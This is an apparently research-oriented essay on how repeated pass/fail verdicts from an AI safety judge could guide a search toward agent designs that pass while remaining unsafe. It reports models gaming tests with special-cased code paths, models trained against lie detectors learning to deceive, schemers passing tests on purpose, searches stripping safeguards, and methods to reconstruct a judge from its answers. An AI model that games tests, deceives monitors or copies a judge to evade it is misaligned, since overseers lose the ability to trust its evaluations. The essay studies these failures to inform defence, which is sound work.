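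Allowing for one lie adds few questions. From the answers to k questions, the questioner has to identify both the number and which answer, if any, was false. There are k + 1 cases for each of N numbers, so the questioner needs N(k + 1) ≤ 2ᵏ. *Error-Tolerant Exact Query Learning of Finite Set Partitions with Same-Cluster Oracle* (2023) reports that when N is even, the smallest k that satisfies this is also enough. For the million or so designs with 20 choices, k is 25, five more than with a truthful answerer. If the questioner can ask only whether the number is below some value, as in a threshold sweep, a known strategy needs at most about 35 questions.

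Other work assumes that errors are random. Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent even when a question is repeated. A searcher who asks each question seven times and takes the majority answer will be wrong on about 0.27% of questions. Twenty questions then take 140 verdicts, and all twenty conclusions will be right about 95% of the time. Scheinberg and Xiong note that the number of repetitions grows with the inverse square of the judge's advantage over a coin flip. A judge that is right 60% of the time therefore needs about sixteen times as many repetitions as one that is right 90% of the time.

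Errors probably become more common as two designs get closer in risk, which makes them more damaging to the search. Jamieson and colleagues find that if comparisons are equally reliable no matter how close the designs are, the search closes in on the best design at a roughly exponential rate. If the advantage over guessing shrinks in proportion to the difference between the designs, the error falls only as 1/√T, where T is the number of comparisons, so a tenfold improvement in accuracy takes a hundred times as many comparisons. This slows the final stages of a search far more than the early ones.

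The Scientist AI is meant to give identical answers to identical queries, so repeating a question would not correct a mistaken verdict. Rewording the design might help, but a predictor that misjudges one version will probably misjudge the others too. Consistency makes a search efficient because the searcher doesn't have to repeat queries to average out noise. But it also means the searcher can quickly and confidently settle on a design that was wrongly judged safe.

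### The designers' own warning

Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 that a user could build a system that repeatedly queries the predictor about what an agent would do to achieve some goal, and then carries out the answers. Feeding new observations into each query would also give the system up-to-date information about its own situation. They add that a user could do this by accident.

*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) formally defines systems like this, in which fixed controller code stores text and queries one or more models. Between queries, the code follows deterministic rules to update the stored text, send another query or stop. The definition doesn't require models to return long answers, so one could be a judge that returns only "pass" or "fail".

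The warning applies to verdicts only with some changes. The user in the 2025 paper gets plans from the predictor, whereas a pass-or-fail judge supplies none, so the surrounding program has to come up with them. On the other hand, an agent designed with the help of verdicts no longer needs the predictor once it is finished, so it keeps working if the operator cuts off access, unlike an agent that consults the predictor at every step.

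Bengio and colleagues propose using a second instance of the predictor as a guardrail that screens both questions and answers. They say technical measures alone will not be enough, and also call for legislation and international treaties. A guardrail that screens each query separately may miss a search for agent designs, because each question in the search can be an ordinary request for a safety check.

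### What the searcher has to bring

Many of these methods rely on unusual questions, with variable thresholds, partial designs or built-in lotteries. An operator could rule these out by insisting on complete designs and a fixed threshold. That would help a great deal if only one combination passes, since the searcher would be back to trying designs one at a time. It would help much less if the choices affect risk separately, because the searcher could still take a complete borderline design and flip each choice in turn. All 20 variations could even go to the judge in a single batch, since none of them depends on the verdict on another.

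The searcher also has to propose designs worth judging. In the example with 20 choices, the searcher already knew which choices mattered and that some combination of them would work. Learning that may be the hardest part of the research. The algorithm of Lee and colleagues needs a starting design known to pass, and room to vary every setting slightly without failing. A program that does nothing would probably pass, but it may be a long way from any useful agent, with many failing designs in between.

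Finally, the number of settings has to be small. A modern AI model can have billions of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. For a billion weights, n² is 10¹⁸, and a judge answering a thousand queries a second would need about 30 million years to give that many verdicts. Ordinary training sets the weights without the judge, so verdicts could instead guide the choice of the training recipe, the tools and the permissions, which may come down to a few dozen settings.

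## The case that discarding failed designs differs from optimizing against the test

A searcher who redesigns after every verdict is pushing toward whatever the judge will pass. A searcher can instead propose designs without regard to the judge's earlier verdicts and discard the ones that fail. In March 2025, Matt MacDermott, a co-author of the 2025 Scientist AI proposal, argued that discarding designs this way is different in kind from optimizing against a test.

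His example concerns whole AI systems that are either *aligned*, meaning they pursue the goals their developers intended, or misaligned. A developer has a long list of training ideas, but only 10% produce an aligned system. The developer also has a fairly good test, which 90% of aligned systems and 10% of misaligned ones pass. But the test is easy to circumvent, because a small change to the weights of any misaligned system that fails would make it pass without making it aligned.

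### Training on the test or discarding failures

The developer could build the test into training by adding a penalty for failing it. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the total penalty. For a misaligned system that would have failed, the easiest fix is a small change that alters the verdict but not the goals. Nearly every system then passes, so passing is no evidence of alignment, and the chance that the system is aligned stays at 10%. MacDermott calls this result probable, not certain, because nobody can be sure how the extra penalty would change training.

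Alternatively, the developer could leave the test until training is over, discard any system that fails, and train a new one using another random idea from the list. Statisticians call this *rejection sampling*. Out of 1,000 systems trained this way, 100 are aligned and 90 of those pass. The other 900 are misaligned, and 90 of those pass too. Half of the passing systems are therefore aligned. Bayes' rule gives the same answer in terms of odds:

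odds of alignment after a pass = odds before × (pass rate of aligned systems ÷ pass rate of misaligned systems) = 1/9 × 0.9/0.1 = 1, or 50%.

Repeating the procedure until something passes doesn't weaken this evidence. Each attempt has a 9% chance of producing an aligned system that passes, a 9% chance of producing a misaligned system that passes, and an 82% chance of failing, after which the developer starts over. However many attempts it takes, the system that passes is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned. The developer has to train about 5.6 systems on average to get a pass. With two independent tests of this quality, a system that passed both would have a 90% chance of being aligned, and the developer would have to train about 11 on average.

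Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. MacDermott argues that this depends on how they pursue the target. He imagines that Alice and Bob each want to give £1,000,000 to a French speaker, and test people by asking them to translate "I want a million pounds" into French. Alice stops strangers in the street, and the first one who can translate it very probably speaks French. Bob puts up a poster announcing the test and the prize. Anyone who reads it can get the translation from a chatbot, so Bob's winner is no more likely to speak French than any other passerby.

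### Ideas and tests that fail together

MacDermott concedes that the 50% figure depends heavily on the assumed numbers. If only 1% of ideas work and aligned systems are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a passing system has about a 2% chance of being aligned.

The calculation also assumes that each idea succeeds or fails independently. Ideas from one research community, tried on similar models and data, may well succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea on the list works and a 90% chance that none does. A developer who keeps trying ideas will eventually get a pass in both cases, so the chance that the passing system is aligned is 10%, the same as with no test.

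Each earlier failure then makes it more likely that nothing on the list works. A pass on the first attempt still means a 50% chance of alignment, but a pass on the second means 10% and a pass on the third about 1%. In a milder case, there is a 20% chance that half of the ideas work and an 80% chance that none do. The base rate is again 10%, and the first system to pass has an 18% chance of being aligned.

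There is little evidence about how strongly real ideas are linked. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail. They concluded that three of the techniques share almost all of their weaknesses. These three are easy to adopt and fit the standard way of training language models. The Scientist AI mostly avoids those weaknesses but would reduce performance much more. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it rests more on argument than on experiments. If they are right, a list of variations on current methods is closer to the extreme case than to MacDermott's.

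Tests can fail together too. Dung and Mai point out that ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail at once one time in ten billion if their failures were independent, but one time in ten if they were perfectly correlated. If MacDermott's two tests always gave the same verdict, a design that passed both would have a 50% chance of being aligned instead of 90%.

### Failures that tests rarely trigger

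Two tests that only observe a system's behavior are likely to share a blind spot. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, considers a system that behaves exactly like a safe one except on certain inputs, called triggers. If a share ε of test inputs are triggers, m randomly chosen inputs miss all of them with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ. When one input in 1,000 is a trigger, a tester needs about 3,000 inputs for a 95% chance of hitting one, and about 4,600 for a 99% chance. Triggers may be much more common in use than in testing. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car that was rarely tested in snow but whose owner drives only in a snowy region.

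Discarding failures doesn't solve this problem, because the misaligned systems with the rarest triggers are the most likely to pass. Suppose half of all misaligned systems misbehave on one input in 100 and the other half on one in 10,000, and the test uses 500 random inputs. Fewer than 1% of the systems with common triggers pass, compared with 95% of those with rare ones. More than 99% of the misaligned systems that pass therefore have rare triggers, and nearly all of those would pass another test of the same kind.

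The theorems assume that the tester sees only outputs and that the system gives no sign of trouble on inputs other than its triggers. They also concern worst cases, and Srivastava says they do not imply that typical trained models have hidden triggers. If triggers are scattered at random, choosing each input in light of earlier results still does not help the tester, but the guaranteed error is much smaller because the triggers are, on average, as rare in use as in testing. A judge that could examine a design's weights or training recipe would not be limited to outputs. Srivastava shows that a sufficiently accurate probe of a system's internals can get around the limit. The Scientist AI might also give some weight to the theory that a design has a hidden trigger, even if no test had set one off.

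Some misaligned systems might pass because passing serves their goals. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on how training shapes what AI systems pursue, explains that held-out tests are hard for many misaligned systems to pass. For example, developers can offer a high reward for a harmful action. A system that seeks only reward will take the offer and reveal itself. But a *schemer*, which wants to be deployed so it can pursue another goal later, has good reason to refuse.

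If 50 of MacDermott's 900 misaligned systems were schemers and 90% of those schemers passed, they would account for 45 of the 90 false passes. A passing system would still have a 50% chance of being aligned, but the false passes would be much more dangerous on average than the misaligned systems the developer started with.

### Training and testing as a continuum

A published reply to MacDermott rejects the sharp line between training on a signal and holding it back for testing. Ordinary training already rewards many things that are at least slightly correlated with alignment, so the 10% base rate is not a natural starting point that developers have to preserve. The odds of alignment after a pass equal the odds before it multiplied by the ratio of the aligned pass rate to the misaligned pass rate, and training can change both factors. Training on the test will usually lower the ratio, but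 it might also make alignment more common. In MacDermott's example, making the test useless would cut the ratio from 9 to 1, but raising the base rate from 10% to 50% would fully compensate.

Experiments with lie detectors support the claim that training against a test can have different results. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) used a detector to help label answers as truthful or deceptive, then trained language models on the labels. They set the rewards so that the best strategy was to lie without getting caught. Some models learned to do this, deceiving more than 85% of the time. Others learned to be honest, especially when the detector caught enough lies or training kept the model close enough to its original behavior.

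Exploration also mattered. The evasive models had generated new answers during training and adjusted to the scores those answers received. When models learned only from a fixed set of answers, deception stayed below 25% at realistic levels of detector accuracy. This fits MacDermott's view that the effect of a test depends on how a search uses it, though it also shows that training on a test can sometimes work. Earlier training had already encouraged honesty in these models, so starting with less honest ones might have given worse results.

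The reply's author also considers cost, imagining training runs at $10 billion each. At that price, MacDermott's procedure would cost about $56 billion on average, and a developer who could afford only three runs would have a 55% chance of never getting a pass. The author recommends using a good test on throwaway runs to identify bad ideas and drop them. This is sensible advice, especially if related ideas tend to fail together. But a developer who follows it no longer draws ideas at random, because the early verdicts influence what the developer tries next.

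### Proposals that respond to verdicts

MacDermott acknowledges that real developers use earlier scores to choose their next ideas, and usually aim for the highest score instead of stopping at the first design that passes. He thinks this is still much closer to drawing designs at random than to training on the test, and that it causes far less overfitting in practice.

The effect of repeated verdicts depends on what the searcher learns from them. The searcher might learn to avoid the judge's objections without making the designs safer. If this raised the pass rate of misaligned designs from 10% to 50%, the chance that a passing design is aligned would fall from 50% to about 17%. If it raised the rate to 90%, misaligned designs would pass as often as aligned ones. The chance would then be 10%, the same as before testing. The searcher might instead learn what makes designs aligned and propose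 more aligned designs.

| What the searcher has learned | Aligned share of proposals | Pass rate of misaligned designs | Designs tried on average | Chance that a passing design is aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 10% | 5.6 | 50% |
| Some ways around the test | 10% | 50% | 1.9 | 17% |
| Reliable ways around the test | 10% | 90% | 1.1 | 10% |
| How to make designs aligned | 55% | 10% | 1.9 | 92% |

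The verdicts may not show whether the searcher has learned how to make aligned designs or has found some ways around the test. In both cases, 54% of proposals pass and the search seems to be going well. A held-out test could distinguish the two cases. If it were as accurate as the original test and made independent errors, it would pass about 83% of the surviving designs in the first case but only about 23% in the second.

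A searcher could learn to get around the test without meaning to, because the test can be much better at catching some designs than others. *AuditBench* (Conmy, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) measured how well an automated investigator could uncover hidden behaviors, such as secret geopolitical loyalties, in 56 language models built to have them. Success varied greatly with the training method, and models trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations. A searcher who drops the training recipes that often fail and keeps those that often pass may therefore drift toward recipes that hide problems well.

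Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, simulated a similar drift in populations of models. Each model holds a set of beliefs, and each belief has a test score and a real value, which may be negative. Models that score well on a fixed test are more likely to be copied into the next generation. When the scores were uncorrelated with real value, the share of *deceptive* beliefs, which score well but do harm, rose from an expected 25% to about 35%.

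In another version, Eicher drew 10% of the beliefs from a deceptive cluster, and about 32% of the final population's beliefs were deceptive. The gap between these figures overstates the effect of selection, because the other clusters can also produce beliefs that count as deceptive. The simulation is too simple to predict how quickly real designs would drift, but it shows how a fixed test can make deception more common when new designs are based on earlier successful ones.

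The counting argument roughly measures how much the searcher's method matters. A searcher who lists k designs in advance and keeps the first one that passes can end up with only k different designs, so the verdicts can multiply the chance of hitting a target by at most k. If every proposal can depend on all the earlier verdicts, the limit is 2ᵏ. For twenty verdicts, the limits are 20 and about a million. MacDermott's argument is strongest when the searcher lists designs in advance, and the case for a guided search is strongest when the searcher redesigns after every verdict. The two views differ mainly on how far a real searcher's proposals depend on earlier verdicts.

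## What happens when test results guide a real search

Developers already use test results to choose what to try next, and researchers can measure the effect by scoring the resulting design on a held-out test. Many of these searches find real improvements and also exploit weaknesses in the test, sometimes in the same run. The balance between the two depends heavily on how many cases the test contains and whether a design can recognize them.

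### Learning from pass or fail

The most familiar search of this kind is *reinforcement learning* (RL), which trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs. *RAPID* (2025) describes a version in which a language model writes a complete answer to a math or coding problem. A checker then returns a reward, such as 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is not, without indicating which step went wrong.

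One common method, GRPO, has the model answer each question several times and compares the rewards. Suppose it makes eight attempts and two are correct. The average reward is 0.25, so each correct attempt is 0.75 above average and each wrong one is 0.25 below. Training adjusts the model's weights to make every step of the two correct attempts more likely and every step of the six wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these differences. Some useless steps in the correct attempts also become more likely, but over many questions, useful steps appear in correct attempts more often.

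If all eight attempts fail, the differences are all zero and the model learns nothing. *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)* (2025) describes a model that had to sort words into categories. When only exact matches earned a reward, correct answers were so rare that the average reward stayed near zero for 100,000 attempts. With partial credit for answers close in meaning, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to between 0.35 and 0.5. Similarly, when all of a searcher's designs fail the judge, the verdicts don't help the searcher improve them.

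Even when some attempts succeed, each one provides little information. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for a training library, gives a figure of roughly one bit per attempt. A training run with 10,000 problems and 32 attempts at each therefore receives at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. A model that learns to predict ordinary text gets a signal from every *token*, which is a word or a piece of one. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* roughly estimates this signal at about 3 bits per token for GPT-4. At that rate, a model would get about 320,000 bits from reading one novel.

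RL nevertheless produces large gains, which the essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) calls puzzling. Part of the explanation is probably that the model already has much of the ability and needs only a little information to use it reliably. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of the open language model OLMo-2 saved at different points in its original training. Two of them each solved 3.5% of a set of synthetic arithmetic problems. After the same RL with rewards for correct answers, the best run from one version reached 8.5%, while the best run from the other reached 55%.

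Some models improved even when the rewards were random. Mao and colleagues saved answers from one version of a model, assigned them random rewards, and used the scored answers to train a slightly later version. Across 16 runs, the later version gained 4.5 percentage points on average, but in the best run it went from 13.5% to 80%. The random rewards contained no information about which answers were correct, and picking the best of 16 runs adds at most 4 bits of information.

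This is consistent with the counting bound, which depends on the searcher's chance of success without any verdicts. A model that can nearly do a task may need only a few bits. Learning an arbitrary answer from verdicts is much harder. The blog post *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* reports 60 training runs in which models had to memorize a random number from 1 to N. Models that saw the number learned it in a roughly constant number of attempts, while models told only "right" or "wrong" needed a number of attempts that grew in proportion to N.

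### Keeping whatever scores better

Many searches for better agents keep the model's weights fixed and use hill climbing to improve the instructions and code around it. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied this with small Qwen models that rewrote their own instructions. In each generation, a model wrote four new versions and adopted the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of test questions. Hu and Tang also scored the resulting instructions on 600 held-out questions.

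The winner's test score tends to be too high even if nothing exploits the test, because the winner is often the version that got lucky. Suppose four versions would each answer 70% of all possible questions correctly. On a random sample of 16 questions, a typical score is off by about 11 points, and the best of four independent scores is on average about 12 points too high. With 256 questions, the best score is on average only about 3 points too high.

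Hu and Tang found gaps of about this size. The final test score was 13 to 20 points above held-out accuracy with 16 test questions, depending on the task and model, and 1 to 5 points above with 256. The larger test also led to better instructions on a question-classification task, where the smaller model's real gain rose from 13.7 to 24.2 points. On grade-school math problems, a larger test made no clear difference, and no version of the loop gained more than 3.1 points.

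Sometimes nearly all of the reported gain was false. When loops with 16 questions were run on sorting messages from bank customers, the reported gain averaged 12.5 points, but held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points, which is within the margin of error. The gains reported by GEPA, a widely used program for improving instructions, were also too high. With 16 questions, its reported gain was 38.8 points on question classification, where the real gain was 19.2, and 18.8 points on the banking messages, where the real gain was 1.2.

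After the first generation, most rewrites made the instructions worse, and only 4% to 39% improved on the version they would have replaced. When most rewrites are bad, the search depends heavily on the test to reject them, and a small test lets many through.

### Programs that recognize the test

Test scores can mislead because of luck, but also because a program treats the test cases specially. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, found that language models often wrote such programs, although nobody had asked them to.

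He used 22 tasks that involve writing fast programs for graphics chips. Ten come from scientific computing and twelve from cryptography. Three of the leading models at the time, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, worked on the tasks in 65 separate runs of 10 to 15 rounds each. In each round, the model saw the task description, the best program so far and the results of the last test, and then wrote a new version. The new version replaced the best program only if it scored higher.

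The score measured speed on a few *configurations* (usually three), which are settings such as input size. A program that gave a wrong answer on any of them scored zero. Each task also had a held-out configuration, with a different size, different parameters or a different kind of data. Gallego tested only the final program on it, once, after the search ended.

In 53 runs, the final program was at least 5% faster than the starting program on the tested configurations. In 37 of these, the improvement carried over to the held-out configuration. For example, models sped up one cryptographic task by a factor of between 4.8 and 27 even on a held-out configuration with different underlying arithmetic. In the other 16 runs, or 30%, the improvement did not carry over. An audit of those programs identified the causes:

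| Why the improvement did not carry over | Runs |
|---|---|
| The program was tuned for the tested configurations and neglected others | 9 |
| The program gave wrong answers in a part of the code that no test had run | 2 |
| The method suited the sizes or data in the test but not the new ones | 3 |
| The hardware left almost no room for a speedup on the held-out configuration | 2 |

The last two runs involved no gaming, so about 26% of the wins failed because the search had fitted the program to the test. The line between the categories is not sharp. Claude Fable 5 did the audit. A second AI auditor graded the cases without seeing the first one's grades and agreed with it on 15 of 21, and on 18 of 21 about whether a case involved gaming or overfitting at all.

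One of the nine programs handled part of a cryptographic proof in which a number d, the degree, can vary. All the tested configurations had d = 2. In the fourth round, Claude Opus 4.7 added a fast path for d = 2 and left a slow general path for other values. The final program was 8.14 times as fast as the original on the tested configurations. On the held-out configuration, with d = 3, it ran at 0.90 times the original speed. The task description prohibited building such values into the program as constants. The new code met this rule because it read d at run time and then checked whether it was 2.

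A person could spot this trick by reading the code, but other cases are harder to spot. In one, nothing in the code checked which configuration it was running on. Opus rewrote a shared routine, which doubled the speed under the tested settings, but the held-out setting used the routine many more times in each calculation. This overloaded the chip's fast memory, and the program ran at about a third of its original speed.

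Three of the task descriptions accidentally revealed the held-out configuration. In four runs, a model wrote a special path for it and passed the held-out test, and Gallego counted these runs as successes. He then reran the three tasks with all three models, both with the original descriptions and with the revealing details removed. In the reruns, four programs had special paths that depended on those details, and these paths disappeared when he removed the details.

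The effect on the results was smaller. The final program passed the held-out test in seven of nine runs with the leak and eight of nine without it. In one case, though, the leak hid a serious failure. GPT-5.5's program for a task with a new arithmetic modulus was 2.31 times as fast as the original when the description listed that modulus, but only 0.68 times as fast when it did not.

After each round, the model saw any compiler errors and the program's speed and correctness on each tested configuration. This is much more than pass or fail, so the 30% figure does not measure what would happen with one-bit answers. The figure also comes from a small study with one run for each model and task on one type of chip. When Gallego repeated three of the runs, one gained nothing the second time. In another, the program for cryptographic proofs lost almost exactly as much speed on the held-out configuration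 as before, but through a different shortcut.

Less feedback might have slowed the search. In *SABLE*, Li and Kim (2026) removed individual types of feedback from a loop in which language models designed circuits. Depending on which type they removed, the search either got measurably worse or satisfied a weaker specification without warning. They tested only one model, and even their reduced feedback gave much more information than a yes-or-no verdict.

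### What one-bit comparisons can do in theory

Gallego also proves two results about how far a test score can drift from the truth when a searcher keeps reusing the test. A program's true score is its average over all the cases that the test could have included, and its measured score is its average over the N cases that the test happens to contain. Let B be the range of possible scores and k the number of bits of feedback that the searcher receives. With probability at least 1 − β, no program in the search has a true score more than r below its measured score, where

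r = B × √( ((k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / (2N) ).

The error therefore grows roughly with the square root of k/N. The proof begins like the transcript-counting argument. With k bits of feedback, the search can reach at most 2ᵏ⁺¹ programs, all of which can be listed in advance. Each program is fixed before the test cases are drawn, so a standard inequality limits the chance that it performs much better on those cases than it would in general. Adding up these small chances gives the bound.

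With 10 rounds, one bit per round and 95% confidence, a test with 3 cases gives a possible error r of about 1.33B. This is larger than B, the whole range of scores, so the test certifies nothing. To reduce r to a tenth of the range, the test needs about 530 cases. Gallego's loop actually returned about 1,920 bits over 10 rounds because it reported speeds as precise numbers. At that rate, the test would need about 67,000 cases to reduce r that far.

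The same calculation shows how many extra test cases a searcher needs when adapting to the results. Testing a single program chosen in advance would take about 150 cases for this level of precision. The table compares a searcher who writes down all the programs before the first test, as in pure rejection sampling, with one who revises the program after every yes-or-no answer.

| Rounds | Cases needed if the programs are listed in advance | Cases needed if each program depends on earlier answers |
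|---|---|---|
| 10 | 270 | 530 |
| 100 | 380 | 3,700 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 35,000 |

These numbers are bounds that hold even for the worst possible searcher, and an ordinary one may cause much less error. Gallego's second result shows that a searcher that gets only one-bit answers can reach the same rate of error, up to a constant factor, if its programs can distinguish between the kinds of test case.

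Suppose a test has 48 cases drawn from 12 equally common types, and the searcher does not know how many of each type it contains. The searcher writes a program that scores 50 points higher than usual on type 1 and 50 points lower on type 2, and asks whether it beats a neutral program. If it does, the test has more cases of type 1 than of type 2. Five more comparisons do the same for the other five pairs. The searcher then writes a final program that does well on the type with more test cases in each pair and badly on the other.

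Over all possible cases, this program is no better than the neutral one, because every gain comes with an equal loss. But on this test it scores about 14 points higher on average in Gallego's simulation, and his theorem guarantees an average gain of at least 3 points. The searcher needed only six bits to get this false improvement. Gallego verified the proofs in the proof checker Lean, taking two classical inequalities as given.

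The attack fails if there are far too many types to name. Gallego contrasts a held-out modulus, which a model can guess because cryptographic standards use only a handful, with a held-out input size drawn from about 100,000 possibilities. A program with special paths for a few sizes has almost no chance of including the held-out one. But it could still gain by handling a whole range of sizes differently, or by using a method that suits the typical data.

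For agent designs, the analogous danger is an agent that behaves well only in situations it recognizes from the judge's tests. The formula for r applies most directly if the judge runs each design on a random sample of situations. It applies less directly to a predictor that estimates risk from a description of the design, because such a predictor has no N and its errors come from mistaken assumptions about agents rather than bad luck in sampling.

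### Tests that survived years of reuse

Two studies from 2019 found that much of the progress in machine learning was real, so reusing a test does not always ruin it this quickly.

ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, was the main test of image recognition for much of the 2010s, and researchers tuned and compared models on the same 50,000 images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs, Schmidt and Shankar gathered new photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. The models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. But models that did better on the old images also tended to do better on the new ones, usually by a slightly larger margin. If the later models had owed their lead to overfitting, that lead should have shrunk. Recht and his co-authors concluded that the new images were probably a little harder.

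*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs and colleagues, examines more than 100 competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model. Contestants can submit many times and see their score on one part of the test data, but the final ranking depends on another part that they never see. The two sets of scores were usually close, with little evidence of substantial overfitting.

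Large tests are only part of the explanation. By Gallego's formula, 1,000 one-bit comparisons on 50,000 images could still leave an error of about 8 percentage points, and researchers received more than one bit each time. But they did not search in the most damaging way. Most were trying out general methods, such as new network architectures, which can't easily single out particular test images. A program for a graphics chip, by contrast, can read its configuration directly and needs only one line of code to treat a particular configuration differently.

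The final tests also differed. Kaggle usually draws its hidden cases from much the same source as the visible ones, whereas Gallego chose held-out configurations unlike those in the search. Some of his 30% therefore reflects a harder final test. The harder test is probably more relevant for an agent, since people will use the agent in situations its developers did not try.

More recent leaderboards give more cause for concern. Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks language models by asking users to vote for the better of two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper by Singh and colleagues, found that a few companies could test many versions there privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions are equally good and their measurement errors are independent, the highest score will on average be about two standard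 errors too high. Hu and Tang found the same effect in automated loops, but here people chose which result to publish.

### Safety tests in searches for agent designs

Several groups have run this kind of loop on agent designs and included safety in the test. None of their experiments gave the searcher only a pass-or-fail verdict on safety, but they are much closer to that situation than experiments on image classifiers or graphics programs.

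*AgentBreeder* (Rosser and Foerster, 2025) started with seven ways of combining several copies of a language model into one system. Over 20 generations, another model modified and combined the best designs so far. Each design got a capability score from a standard benchmark and a safety score from its responses to 100 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. A language model judged these responses using yes-or-no questions based on the principles Anthropic wrote for its Claude models.

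The search made the designs much safer by this measure. On held-out prompts, the safest original design scored 40.8%, while the winners of three separate searches scored 86.0%, 84.4% and 49.2%, an average relative improvement of 79.4%. But some designs got high safety scores by refusing to answer questions outside their domain. One scored 95.2% for safety but only 49.6% on a separate test of helpfulness, on which the original designs all scored above 85%. Rosser and Foerster excluded such designs when they chose the winners, so the results depended on people noticing a problem that did not show up in the safety score.

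Other groups build this protection into the search by keeping a change only if the agent remains useful. In *SHE* (Qu, Mao and colleagues, 2026), a language model studied records of an agent's failures and edited its safety rules, memory and tool permissions. On a benchmark that the search had not used, the agent's average harm score fell from 19.8% to 9.8%.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution Under Fire*, searched for scaffolding that would protect an agent from malicious instructions hidden in emails and web pages. The scaffolding they found reduced the success rate of attacks on their benchmark from 50.4% to 3.0%. Used unchanged with a different model, it reduced the rate from 32.1% to 0.9%. They then searched for new attacks against their best designs and found 82 that succeeded without disrupting the user's task. Of these, 43 worked against all four designs they compared.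 Testing against a fixed set of attacks had therefore missed many weaknesses.

A search can also produce a worse design than the one it started with. In *Harmony Harness* (2026), a loop that rewrote an agent's scaffolding as a single block overfitted it to the search tasks, lowering its combined score from 43.3 to 35.0. Versions that changed separate parts of the scaffolding reached 58.3.

*Masked Erosion* (So, Liu and Long, 2026) reports the closest experiments to a series of verdicts. In one setting, an agent used simulated apps, and its notes sometimes contained another person's login details. Its instructions included four overlapping safeguards, such as a label on each note with its owner's name and an instruction to check that any login details belonged to the person who had asked for help. In most of the search loops, a program proposed deleting one safeguard at random in each round.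 A *gate* then compared the old and new versions on 40 tasks and accepted or rejected the change, so the search received one bit per round.

Either of the two safeguards just described prevented nearly all misuse on its own, so deleting one made almost no visible difference. The simplest gate accepted any change that led to more completed tasks, and five of the six searches that used it ended with an unprotected agent. A stricter gate also ran 120 safety trials and allowed misuse in at most 5% of them, and in none that the old version had handled safely. None of its six searches ended with an unprotected agent, but in five of them one more deletion would have removed the protection. The original design could lose any one safeguard and remain protected.

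The loss mattered when So and colleagues gave the final designs to a weaker model, which relied on different safeguards. With that model, designs that had passed the stricter gate misused login details in 21% of runs. The search had removed a backup that the gate did not measure. The gate's passes were not false in the ordinary sense, because each design was safe with the model used in the gate's tests.

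More test cases did not always help, because a larger test gives better evidence only about what it measures. In another setting, one safeguard made the agent complete fewer tasks. So and colleagues used a gate that measured only task success and accepted a change only if the improvement was statistically significant. All six searches kept the agent protected with 20 tasks per test, but all six lost the protection with 40, because the larger test could detect that removing the safeguard helped the agent finish more tasks.

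So and colleagues tried another gate in the setting with the login details. It tested the new design and every version of that design with one more safeguard removed, and accepted the change only if all of them remained safe. It used about as many safety trials as the stricter gate but kept more safeguards in all six matched searches. With the weaker model, its final designs misused login details in 4% of runs instead of 21%. The gate that required a significant improvement in completed tasks did even better in this setting, at 0.4%, because removing a safeguard there barely helped the agent finish its tasks.

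## Can the judge be reconstructed from its answers?

The searches in these experiments sent every candidate to the real test. A searcher could instead use the judge's verdicts to build an imitation of the judge and try designs on that. The operator could not count, read or stop those trials. The searcher could also train designs directly against the imitation. A bare "fail" doesn't show a training program which way to adjust a design, but someone who runs the imitation can calculate how each small change would affect the design's score.

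Research on what a model's answers reveal uses the word "membership" in two senses. One is the *membership query*, which asks whether an item belongs to an unknown set. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) describes the answer as one bit of information. Each safety verdict answers a membership query about the set of designs that pass. The optimization methods described earlier use these answers to find the best design in the set, but copying the judge requires learning the set itself.

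*Membership inference* means trying to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. For example, a searcher might want to know whether the judge was trained on a report about a certain laboratory accident.

### Recovering a linear rule

A simple judge might score a design by multiplying each feature, such as its running time or budget, by a weight and adding up the results, then fail the design if the total exceeds a threshold. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) shows how to recover the weights of such a *linear rule* from yes-or-no answers, starting with one design that passes and one that fails.

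The searcher changes the failing design one feature at a time to match the passing one. When the verdict flips, the feature that changed last must have some weight. Suppose it is the running time. The searcher uses repeated halving to find the longest running time that passes, then shortens it by one hour to leave a known margin. Next, the searcher raises the budget until the design fails again. If that takes an extra $200, then $200 adds as many points as one hour. Repeating this for every other feature gives all the weights relative to that of running time, which is enough to predict the verdicts.

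Each halving doubles the precision, so finding a weight to within 1% takes about log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 verdicts, or about 130 for 20 features. A searcher who saw only verdicts on random designs would need on the order of 2,000 for a copy that is wrong 1% of the time, because most random designs are far from the threshold and their verdicts barely help locate it. Both figures ignore constant factors, and a 1% error in the weights isn't quite the same as a 1% error rate. But the gap widens with the accuracy required, and at 0.1% error the figures are about 200 and 21,000.

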